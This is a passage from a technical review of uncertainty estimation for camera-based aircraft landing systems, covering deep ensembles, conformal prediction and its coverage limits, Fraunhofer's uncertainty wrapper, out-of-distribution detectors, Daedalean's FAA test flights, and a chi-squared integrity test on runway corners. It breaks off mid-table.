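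Hofman and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2026, also with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and three runs per method. They let each method reject the images with the highest total uncertainty and measured its accuracy on the rest, across all rejection rates. The plain network was highly competitive, and evidential networks consistently did worse. A ten-member ensemble clearly beat the plain network at recognising unfamiliar images, which were photographs of textures and of plants and animals from outside ImageNet.

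The ensemble may have been at a disadvantage because all ten members started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet, and differed only through the randomness of further training. Their predictions may therefore have varied less than those of networks trained from scratch. Many engineers will face the same constraint, because training a large vision network from scratch ten times is expensive.

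The two benchmarks and the survey disagree most about distance-aware methods. DDU belongs to a group that Gillis and Trappenberg rate highly for recognising unfamiliar inputs, but it came last on ImageNet in the study by Mucsányi and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.675, where 0.5 is chance. This may be partly because Mucsányi and colleagues used moderately corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs, while many earlier papers used entirely different image collections. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs popular in this field, the methods ranked substantially differently on nine of thirteen tasks. An engineer choosing a method for a landing camera should therefore give little weight to rankings from small photographs, or from any classification task, since the camera has to estimate a position.

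### Ensembles as Bayesian averages, and their shared blind spots

Statisticians have criticised deep ensembles because the training procedure has no explicit prior or posterior. Wilson and Izmailov replied in 2020 that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average, which is an integral over the posterior. A good approximation has to include all the important peaks of the posterior. Networks with different starting weights tend to end up at different peaks, whereas variational inference and dropout explore the area around one. On this view, five networks at five peaks may approximate the integral better than 100 draws around a single peak, which would explain why ensembles often beat methods derived more directly from Bayesian theory.

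The approximation is still loose because an ensemble gives every member equal weight, while the posterior would give more weight to a broad, well-fitting peak than to a narrow one. Anchored ensembles come closer by drawing a random set of network weights from the prior for each member and penalising the member's distance from it during training. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this recovers the exact posterior only under restrictive conditions.

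A correct posterior would not be enough either, because it covers only the networks the chosen architecture can represent and assumes that the training data are accurate. If the labels in every training image place the runway's edge half a metre too far out, every plausible set of weights will reproduce the error.

The members of an ensemble have the same architecture and training data, so they can be wrong together where data are scarce. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, illustrate this with an ensemble fitted to points along a curve. In one stretch with few points, the networks all continue the trend from either side and agree closely. Brando and colleagues conclude that networks are not guaranteed to disagree more in regions with less data. This problem may be worse for larger networks. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2025 study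 in which disagreement between nominally independent members collapsed as models grew.

Suppose the error of each of M networks on a certain kind of image has a standard deviation of 5 m, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of ρ. The expected variance between the networks is 25(1 − ρ), and the error of their average has a variance of 25(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). With ρ = 0.8 and five networks, the spread implies a standard deviation of 2.2 m, but the error of the average has a standard deviation of 4.6 m. With 100 networks, the spread still implies 2.2 m, and the standard deviation of the average's error falls only to 4.5 m.

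Developers can try to reduce ρ by making the ensemble more diverse, as Valentin does in his proposed landing network. DARE, a method in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, makes each member's weights as large as possible while the member still performs well on the training data, so that the outputs scatter on unfamiliar images. But the spread then depends on how strongly the developer enlarges the weights, much as it depends on the dropout rate in Monte Carlo dropout. Engineers also cannot determine ρ from the spread alone, because an error shared by every network does not change the spread. To measure ρ, they have to compare the predictions with known positions, and a value measured on dry runways may not hold for runways with snow.

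## Conformal prediction: a coverage guarantee for any network

An engineer can use recorded errors to put an interval around any network's prediction so that the interval contains the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing this method, conformal prediction, in the late 1990s. On this view, the engineer does not have to trust the network's own probabilities, because the guarantee holds however good or bad the network is. Haußmann and colleagues contrast conformal prediction with deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks, which rely more heavily on empirical checks.

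### From recorded errors to an interval

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It needs a finished network and a calibration set of n held-out cases. The engineer then takes four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a possible answer fits the network's output. For the landing network, this can be the distance between a position and the network's estimate, divided by the predicted standard deviation.
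2. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration case.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. Call this value q.
4. For each new image, output all answers with a score of at most q.

Suppose the engineer has 99 calibration images, each from a different approach, and wants 90% coverage. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. An image with an error of 6 m and a predicted standard deviation of 4 m has a score of 1.5. If the 90th smallest score is 2.1, the interval for every new image is the predicted position plus or minus 2.1 predicted standard deviations. The interval extends 9.45 m to either side when the predicted standard deviation is 4.5 m, and 4.2 m when it is 2 m.

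With calibrated Gaussian distributions, 1.64 standard deviations would be enough for 90% coverage. A value of 2.1 therefore suggests that the network's standard deviations are too small or that its errors have fat tails. The engineer doesn't need to find out which, because q corrects for both at the 90% level.

A poor network makes the intervals wider but doesn't lower their coverage. Even if its standard deviations were random numbers, the intervals would contain the true position 90% of the time, though the controller couldn't use their widths to decide which images to distrust.

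Angelopoulos and Bates prefer a different score where possible, because a standard deviation has no fixed relation to the quantiles of the errors. They train the network to output the 5% and 95% quantiles directly. The score is then how far the true value lies outside these quantiles, and it is negative if the value lies between them. If the network outputs 3 m and 12 m and q is 1.5 m, the interval runs from 1.5 m to 13.5 m.

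For a classifier, the simplest score is 1 minus the softmax probability of the class. Suppose q is 0.96 for the network that gave "clear" a probability of 0.94, "vehicle" 0.05 and "animal" 0.02. The set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.04, so it contains "clear" and "vehicle", and a cautious controller would go around. A score can also come from a Bayesian network or an ensemble, so engineers can combine conformal prediction with the methods of the last two sections.

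### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption.

If the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new image's true position are sorted into one list, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places (ignoring ties), because no case is special. The interval contains the true position exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means it is in one of the first 90 places. The probability of this is 90/100. For other values of n and α, the same argument gives a coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

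This argument does not depend on the network or on the distribution of its errors. The finite-data guarantee for Dheur and Ben Taieb's recalibration table has the same basis.

But exchangeability is easy to violate. Images from a single approach share the runway, the weather and the dirt on the lens, so their errors tend to be similar. A hundred images from each of 99 approaches are closer to 99 independent cases than to 9,900, and an engineer who counted them as 9,900 would be far too confident in q.

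### The luck of one calibration set

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images, but the engineer has only one calibration set. If its images happen to be easy, q will be too small for as long as the system uses that value.

The coverage that a particular set produces is the share of all possible scores that lie below its q. To see how this share varies, replace each calibration score by the share of all possible scores that lie below it. These shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The 90th smallest of 99 such numbers follows a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, as a short proof in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) confirms. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is

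√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.03.

About 6% of calibration sets give a coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, and that the lower tail of this distribution shows how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

An engineer can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a larger score. With the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, only about 2.5% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, but the intervals are wider. More calibration data also help. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%, although much smaller error rates require more.

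### Boxes around a runway

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the first stage of a camera landing system. A detector draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the image to that box before it locates the runway's corners. The box has to contain the whole runway, because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. But if the box is much larger than the runway, the system locates the corners less precisely.

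The researchers trained small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, two fast object detectors, on 11,546 synthetic images of runways seen from approaching aircraft. The test set of 2,315 images also contained real photographs.

Their scores measure how far each side of the true box lies outside the predicted one. The additive version measures this in pixels and moves each side outwards by a fixed amount. The multiplicative version uses fractions of the predicted width or height, so larger boxes get larger margins. Each of the four sides has its own q, calibrated with an error rate of α/4, so the probability that at least one side fails is at most the sum of the four rates, α. Zouzou and colleagues report results only for α = 0.3, so each side may fail 7.5% of the time and the enlarged boxes should contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time.

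| Detector and enlargement | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side | mAP | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | not reported | none | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, additive | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, none | not reported | none | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, additive | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1 | 55.8 |
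| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7 | 52.7 |

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual accuracy measure for detectors. It combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects found. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Zouzou and colleagues introduce conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), which also requires the box to contain the whole runway.

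The original detectors have excellent mAP but almost no C-mAP, because a tight box nearly always cuts off part of the runway on at least one side. Adding a margin of about ten pixels fixes most of this and lowers mAP by 1 to 4 points. C-mAP stays well below the coverage because a box that cuts off part of the runway counts as both a false alarm and a missed runway. With one runway per image, C-mAP is close to the square of the coverage (0.77² is 0.59, and the measured C-mAP is 0.57).

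All four versions exceeded the promised 70%, as expected, because dividing α by four is cautious. But even the best cut off part of the runway in 23% of cases. A landing system would need a far lower error rate and therefore larger margins, for which the paper gives no figures. The scores also come from pairs of predicted and true boxes, so the guarantee doesn't cover runways that the detector misses altogether.

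*TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for use on board spacecraft, applies a similar correction. It corrects each side of the box separately, and the corrections may be negative, so the method also repairs boxes that are systematically too far to one side.

### Bounding an expected loss

Coverage does not distinguish small errors from large ones. If a picture shows ten pedestrians, a detector that misses one and a detector that misses all ten both count as failures. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds an expected loss, such as the average share of pedestrians missed.

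The engineer needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases. For a detector, a higher λ can mean a lower confidence threshold, so that the system keeps more boxes. The loss must have a maximum B and must never rise as λ increases. If R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set, the engineer chooses the smallest λ for which

(n / (n + 1)) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 images, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss may be at most 0.091. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses in 99 cases, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

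The proof extends the ranking argument. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. This setting does not depend on the order of the cases, so by exchangeability the new case's expected loss at λ′ is also at most α. Computing λ′ requires the new case's loss, which is unknown, so the procedure uses the largest possible loss, B, in its place. This adds the term B/(n + 1) and makes the chosen λ at least as large as λ′. A larger λ is more cautious and never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen λ is also at most α.

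Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on a network that marks polyps in images of the gut. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, and set a 10% limit on the expected share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

An expected loss of 10% can mean that the network misses everything in one image out of ten and nothing in the rest. An engineer who fears total failures more than partial ones has to choose a loss that penalises total failures more.

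The condition that caution never increases the loss also rules out some natural loss functions. One example is a loss based on how well a predicted runway box overlaps the true box, because enlarging the predicted box first improves the overlap and then worsens it. The expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum B when the condition fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but may make the system very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead extends the guarantee to stable procedures, whose choice of setting hardly depends on any single calibration case.

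### 90% overall, 60% in fog

The main objection to conformal prediction is that its coverage is only marginal. If 10% of approaches take place in fog, intervals that contain the true position on 93.3% of clear approaches and 60% of foggy ones still satisfy a 90% guarantee.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) applied conformal prediction to photographs of skin lesions. Overall coverage met the guarantee, but the sets contained the right answer more often than the guaranteed rate for harmless moles and less often for every other class, including melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers.

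The landing decision can make the problem worse. If the aircraft lands only when the whole interval lies on the runway, narrow intervals pass more often than wide ones. If the narrowest intervals are overconfident, coverage on the approaches that end in a landing will be below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for small and large sets, which would reveal this shortfall without requiring anyone to identify the conditions that cause it.

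Ideally, the coverage would be 90% for each individual image. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why no useful method can guarantee this. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, had proved that any method that achieves this for every data distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length, except at inputs with a positive probability of recurring exactly. Because the calibration set contains no second copy of the new image, the data cannot rule out, without further assumptions, that the true position for that image is 50 m or 500 m from the estimate, so only an interval that includes every possibility is safe.

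Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 1% of approaches. An engineer can meet it trivially by asking for 99.9% coverage overall. The intervals then miss on at most 0.1% of approaches, and even if all the misses fell into one group of 1%, that group would still have 90% coverage. Raising overall coverage from 90% to 99.9% doubles the width of the intervals if the errors are Gaussian. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does substantially better if the groups can be anything.

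These proofs do not rule out weaker guarantees. An engineer can assume that errors change smoothly between similar images, but the resulting guarantees hold only as the amount of data approaches infinity. She can also name in advance the groups that matter.

### Calibrating each condition separately

The simplest way to guarantee coverage for a named group is to run the algorithm on that group alone, with one q for fog and another for night, for example. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, requires enough calibration cases from each group, exchangeability within the group, and a reliable way to tell in operation which group applies.

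Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used conformal risk control to set the confidence threshold of a YOLOv8 road-traffic detector, aiming to limit the expected share of missed objects to 20%. On real photographs taken in bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all conditions. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the share between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second dataset, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when its threshold was calibrated on clear days. Separate night thresholds brought the share back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

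A car cannot brake for 117 false alarms, so although the guarantee holds for this detector at night, it is unusable in practice. The engineers could not have set the limit much lower, because the detector drew no box for between 11% and 18% of the objects at any threshold. Taylor and colleagues also needed to know the weather, and they were unable to recognise fog from the camera alone.

The researchers propose letting the engineer directly set λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The system keeps a box if its probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). Like the landing rule, this weighs one kind of error against the other and needs calibrated probabilities. The system's probabilities were accurate on the dataset that resembled the training data. In fog, however, about 17% of the boxes given a probability near 9.1% were real objects, so the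 system would discard boxes that it should keep. The researchers plan to add a conformal limit on missed objects but have not yet tested it.

Small groups cause another problem, because 90% coverage requires at least nine calibration cases in each group. With fewer, the required place in the sorted list does not exist, and the correct interval is infinite. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which examines predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease, reports that using the largest available score instead reduces average coverage to n/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases in the group. With five foggy approaches, that would be 83%. In that study, pooling all patients made coverage too low in groups whose errors had fatter tails than average.

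Separate calibration can make coverage less equal across groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) divided survey respondents into 12 groups by race and education. With a single q and a 90% target, coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate calibration raised coverage in the lowest group to 92.5%, but it also raised coverage in groups already above the target, and the overall gap widened.

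Conditions can also overlap, since an approach can be both at night and in rain. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) replaces the single q with one that depends on all the groups an input belongs to, such as a base value plus one amount for night and another for rain. This guarantees at least 90% coverage in every listed group. Coverage in a group exceeds 90% by at most the number of groups divided by the product of (n + 1) and the group's share of cases. With ten groups, 9,999 calibration cases and a group with a 5% share, coverage in that group is between 90% and 92%. With 999 cases, the bound on the excess is 20 percentage points, which has no effect because coverage cannot exceed 100%.

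Adapting to the input can also reduce false alarms. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Blot and colleagues, who let the threshold for marking polyps vary with features of the image. The network found 90.6% of the polyp area, close to the 90% target, and the share of marked area that was actually polyp rose from 39.5% to 45.7%.

All these methods protect only the groups on the list, so 90% coverage in fog may still hide 60% in dense fog.

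### Weighting the calibration cases

If the system has only one overall q, named groups do not help when the mixture of conditions changes, but weighting the calibration cases can. For example, if fog makes up 5% of the calibration set but 20% of winter approaches, the engineer can give each foggy case a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and each clear case 0.80/0.95 = 0.84, then take q from the weighted scores. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that a suitable version of this method restores the coverage guarantee when the change in the mixture is known.

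Engineers can estimate the weights from unlabelled images or weather records, but errors in the weights carry over to the coverage. They must also assume that winter fog affects the network in the same way as the fog in the calibration set. Weighting cannot correct for snow if the calibration set contains none. The guarantee is still an average, now over winter approaches. The method of Gibbs and colleagues relaxes one of these requirements by covering a whole family of possible mixtures at once, provided the engineer specifies the family beforehand.

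When nobody knows how conditions have changed, an engineer can give less weight to calibration cases that are old or unlike the current ones. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2024 test of this idea by Farinhas and colleagues, which used artificial time series with abrupt changes. The weighting reduced the missed share from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. But the theoretical bound includes a term for the remaining difference between calibration and operation. That difference is unknown in practice, so engineers have to choose the weights by judgement and cannot calculate a usable bound.

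### Updating during operation

Another approach is to correct the intervals as results come in. In 2021 Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which changes the working error rate a after each prediction:

new a = a + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the interval did not contain the true value and 0 if it did. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009 and widens the next intervals, while a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one prediction in ten is a miss.

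This method does not need exchangeability. For any sequence of data, even if conditions change constantly, the share of misses approaches α over time. With a starting value of 0.1, the share is within about one percentage point of α after 10,000 predictions.

Instead, the method needs the true value soon after each prediction. Its guarantee covers only the average over time, so very wide intervals on later clear days can offset a run of misses in fog. The correction also takes time. If snow raises the share of misses from 10% to 40%, a falls by an average of only 0.003 per landing, from 0.10 to about 0.07 after ten landings. A larger γ would speed this up, but the width of the intervals would then jump after every miss.

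After each flight, a landing system could obtain the true positions from other instruments on board. It could then widen the intervals for the next aircraft to land in snow, but the first would have to land with the unadjusted intervals.

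## Checks from outside the network, and a landing system that uses one

The first aircraft to land in snow needs a warning before touchdown if its position estimate is unreliable, but the network's predicted uncertainty may not provide one. The network computes the standard deviation from the same image features as the position, so whatever distorts one can distort the other. Valentin and colleagues expect the predicted uncertainties to be calibrated only on data to which the network generalises well.

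Many engineers therefore want to check a network's output against something the network did not produce, such as a record of errors made in similar conditions, the statistics of the training images, a second sensor, or the known shape of the runway.

### Error rates by operating condition

Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper, a separate program that surrounds a finished network and estimates the probability that the network's answer is wrong. Engineers must first define "wrong", for example as a position error of more than 10 m.

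*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the wrapper separates three sources of uncertainty. The first is model fit, the errors that remain even on good images. The second is input quality, which rain or darkness can reduce. The third is scope compliance, whether the system is operating where its developers intended.

For input quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether the sun is less than 5° above the horizon. The answers can come from a rain sensor and a clock. Engineers run the network on images with known positions, and an algorithm picks the questions that best separate conditions with many errors from conditions with few. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, and the engineers count the errors on the held-out images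 that fall in each leaf.

Suppose the network makes 2 errors on 4,000 images in clear daylight and 4 errors on 200 images at dusk in rain. The observed error rates are 0.05% and 2%. The wrapper outputs an upper bound on each leaf's true error rate, at a chosen confidence level, rather than the observed rate, because a small leaf may have a low count by luck. At 99% confidence, the bounds are 0.21% for clear daylight and 5.7% for dusk with rain. The confidence applies to each leaf separately, so a tree with 50 such leaves has about a 40% chance that at least one bound is too low.

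A second model estimates the probability s that the system is outside its scope, for example at an unlisted airport. If q is the bound from the tree and engineers count every out-of-scope case as an error, the total is s + (1 − s)q. If s is 3%, the daylight figure rises from 0.21% to 3.2%.

The wrapper resembles Mondrian conformal prediction, but it fixes the definition of an error and gives the error rate for each group, whereas Mondrian conformal prediction fixes the rate and adjusts the interval. The wrapper's tree also forms the groups automatically, using only factors that the engineers have listed.

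The estimate jumps at the tree's boundaries. If the tree splits on whether the sun is below 5°, the estimated risk can rise from 0.21% to several per cent within a minute at sunset, although the light has barely changed. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries* looks for ways to soften these jumps.

A more basic weakness is that all images in a leaf get the same estimate. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) measures this by splitting the Brier score into three terms:

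Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

The variance depends only on the network's overall error rate. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate cases with different error rates, and unreliability measures miscalibration. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of daytime images and 6% of dusk images, and a fifth of all images are from dusk. The overall error rate is 2%, so the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A wrapper that outputs 1% for day and 6% for dusk has an unreliability of zero, but its resolution is only 0.0004. Knowing the time of day therefore improves the Brier score by only 2%, because it doesn't distinguish the images the network gets wrong from the many it gets right in the same light. Engineers can add the network's own standard deviation as another factor for the tree, and the counted errors then determine how much weight it gets.

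Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles in 2021 and found wrappers especially useful in less than ideal conditions, such as limited training data. Both researchers helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the wrapper to flow cytometry, a technique for measuring cells. The researchers value the wrapper's transparency because users can see which conditions led to a high uncertainty estimate.

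### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The wrapper needs error counts for each condition, which engineers can't get for conditions missing from the data. An out-of-distribution detector doesn't need error counts. It scores how unusual an input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar images. If they set it at the 99th percentile of those images' scores, about 1% of familiar images will cause a false alarm.

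The simplest scores use image statistics such as brightness and contrast. Checking each one separately can miss unusual combinations. Suppose bright images in the training data also tend to have high contrast, with a correlation of 0.8. A picture of sunlit fog may be two standard deviations brighter than average and two standard deviations lower in contrast, and neither value is remarkable alone. The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

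D² = (2² + 2² + 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 2) / (1 − 0.8²) = 40.

For familiar images, D² computed from two statistics averages 2, so the fog stands out. Engineers can compute the same distance from a network's internal features, but feature collapse can then hide the difference between the fog and familiar images.

Another type of detector is an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as the score.

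*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes several detectors for a camera landing system built by the Swiss company Daedalean. One uses a rough position from satellite navigation to check that the aircraft is within the specified range of distances and angles. Another compares the camera image's brightness, contrast, entropy and sharpness with those of the training images. Both are ordinary software without machine learning.

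Their third detector uses the total variance predicted by an ensemble of four networks. It divides each entry of the predicted covariance matrix by typical values from training, reduces the matrix to a single score and compares the score with a threshold. The score clearly separated real runways from false detections collected in flight. Its false alarms were for runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close, because the total variance includes aleatoric uncertainty and so is also high for a familiar but blurred image.

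This third detector is only partly an outside check, because the networks that estimate the position also produce the variance. If all four networks make the same error, the detector may raise no alarm. The first two detectors do not have this weakness, but they can detect only what the engineers chose to measure.

All of these detectors test whether an image is familiar, not whether the estimated position is right. They may raise an alarm at a new airport even when the network has located the runway perfectly, and they may pass an image in which it has misplaced the runway.

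### Daedalean's test flights

Daedalean developed the system in a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which published the resulting report on 23 May 2022 (AVweb, 2022). The system is for small aircraft flying in daylight with at least 4 km of visibility. It provides guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway.

One network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image. The ensemble of four then measures six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the point where its two long edges would meet. Ordinary software combines these with the runway's width from a database to compute the aircraft's position and orientation, and a Kalman filter smooths the results.

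On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carrying the system made 18 approaches in Florida, with FAA staff observing. Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system performed well, including at an airport that was not in the training data. They checked its output against satellite positions, which they estimated had an uncertainty of 10 m, so they could not detect small errors.

Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway, probably because the bridges looked like the runway's two ends. The developers had switched off the out-of-distribution detector because it was unfinished, so the flight does not show whether it would have helped. On two approaches to an airport with parallel runways, the system could not determine which was the right one. It reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance. On another approach, it underestimated distance and height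 because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong.

No uncertainty estimate from the network could reveal the wrong width, because the network had measured the picture correctly. The ensemble's uncertainties were, if anything, too large. On validation images, the standard deviations of the real errors were 51% to 73% of the estimated ones, although Balduzzi and colleagues had excluded one runway with a clear bias.

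They considered using the runway's four corners instead of the six numbers, but rejected the idea because trees can hide the corners, the near ones leave the picture as the aircraft crosses the start of the runway, and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in height. But the six numbers can't be checked for consistency with each other, because the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) also consists of six numbers, so every set of measurements fits some pose exactly.

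### Corners with standard deviations

Romeo Valentin, who co-wrote the Daedalean report, worked with Katz, Carneiro, Walker and Kochenderfer on the 2025 landing system, which also uses runway corners. A network locates the corners and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. A conventional solver computes the pose, and an integrity test then checks whether the corners fit the known runway.

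The network starts from a standard image classifier such as ResNet18. Its last layers reduce a 224 × 224 pixel picture to a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7 cells. For each corner, the network gives every cell a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The predicted corner is the weighted average of the cell positions. For example, if the columns are numbered from 0 to 6, and the weights total 0.2 in column 3 and 0.8 in column 4, the predicted corner is at 3.8, which is 63% of the way across the picture, or pixel 142. Because the average can fall between cells, a coarse grid can give a position to a fraction of a pixel.

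A separate layer outputs the eight standard deviations, two for each corner. The researchers train both outputs with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, as Nix and Weigend did.

The solver knows the real coordinates of the four corners and the properties of the camera. It can therefore compute where each corner would appear from any pose. It searches for the pose that minimises

S = Σ ( (measured coordinate − computed coordinate) / σ )²,

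where the sum runs over the eight coordinates and σ is the network's standard deviation for each. Corners with a large σ count for less. Valentin and colleagues report that standard solvers work when the aircraft is at least 1° above the ground as seen from the runway. At low altitudes, small errors in the corners have a much larger effect on the pose.

### The integrity test

The test comes from satellite navigation. A receiver has four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error), and each satellite provides one measurement. With five or more satellites, the receiver can check whether the measurements agree, which is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) explains that RAIM detects satellite failures and computes the largest position error that the test is not expected to detect. Brown gave the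 first rigorous version, and Walter later weighted each satellite according to its noise.

The landing system has eight measurements and six unknowns, so two measurements are redundant. The value of S at the best pose shows how badly the corners fit the runway. To decide when S is too large, engineers need to know how it varies when nothing is wrong.

At the true pose, S would be the sum of the squares of eight errors, each divided by its standard deviation. If the errors are independent and Gaussian and their standard deviations are calibrated, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom and has a mean of 8. But the solver chooses the pose with the smallest S, which removes part of the error from the sum.

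For small errors, the computed coordinates change almost linearly with the pose. After division by the standard deviations, the measurements can be written as

z = Hx + v.

Here x contains the six unknowns, the matrix H describes how each unknown moves each coordinate, and v contains eight independent Gaussian errors with variance 1. As the pose varies, Hx covers a flat six-dimensional subspace of the eight-dimensional space of measurements. The solver finds the point in this subspace closest to z. This removes the six components of v that lie within the subspace and leaves the two at right angles to it. The errors scatter equally in all directions, so these two components, a and b, are again independent Gaussians with variance 1, and

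S = a² + b².

S therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. It exceeds a threshold t when the point (a, b) lies outside a circle of radius √t. Integrating the Gaussian density over that region gives

Pr(S > t) = exp(−t/2).

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is t = −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21. The system rejects the image if S exceeds t.

The derivation also shows that the test needs more than three visible corners. With only three, the six measurements determine the six unknowns exactly, so S is always zero and the test can never raise an alarm.

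### Why the test needs calibrated deviations

If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than stated, every squared error is 1.44 times as large as it should be. The false-alarm rate becomes

exp(−9.21 / (2 × 1.44)) ≈ 4%.

At ten images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds, so a real system needs a stricter threshold. Setting t to 27.6 gives one false alarm in a million images, but at that threshold the same 20% error multiplies the false alarms by 68.

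Overstated deviations have the opposite effect. If the stated values are 20% too large, false alarms fall from 1% to 0.13%, but the test also misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues explain both effects, but then recommend slight underconfidence, saying that it keeps the test sensitive at the cost of more false alarms. This is backwards, since larger stated deviations make the test less sensitive. An engineer therefore faces a conflict, because overstating the deviations is safer when deciding whether to land but understating them is safer when looking for faults.

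Two formulas in the paper also differ from their standard forms. The printed training loss contains the full logarithm of the variance instead of half of it. For a single coordinate with error e, the loss would be

e² / (2σ²) + ln σ²,

which is lowest at σ² = e²/2. A network trained this way would output standard deviations 29% too small, and the test would raise false alarms on 10% of images instead of 1%. The shortfall in the experiments was smaller than this, so the formula is probably a misprint.

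The printed algorithm for the test rejects an image when the chi-squared probability density at S is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at S = 0, so this rule would reject the images that fit best. The rule would be correct if it used the cumulative probability instead. The algorithm also removes the part explained by the pose before dividing by the standard deviations, which gives the right distribution only if all the standard deviations are equal. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, give the standard version, which divides first and rejects an image when S is too large.

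### Results on recorded runways

Valentin and colleagues used the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. They compared their averaging method with a conventional output layer on three networks.

| Network | Pixel error, conventional layer | Pixel error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
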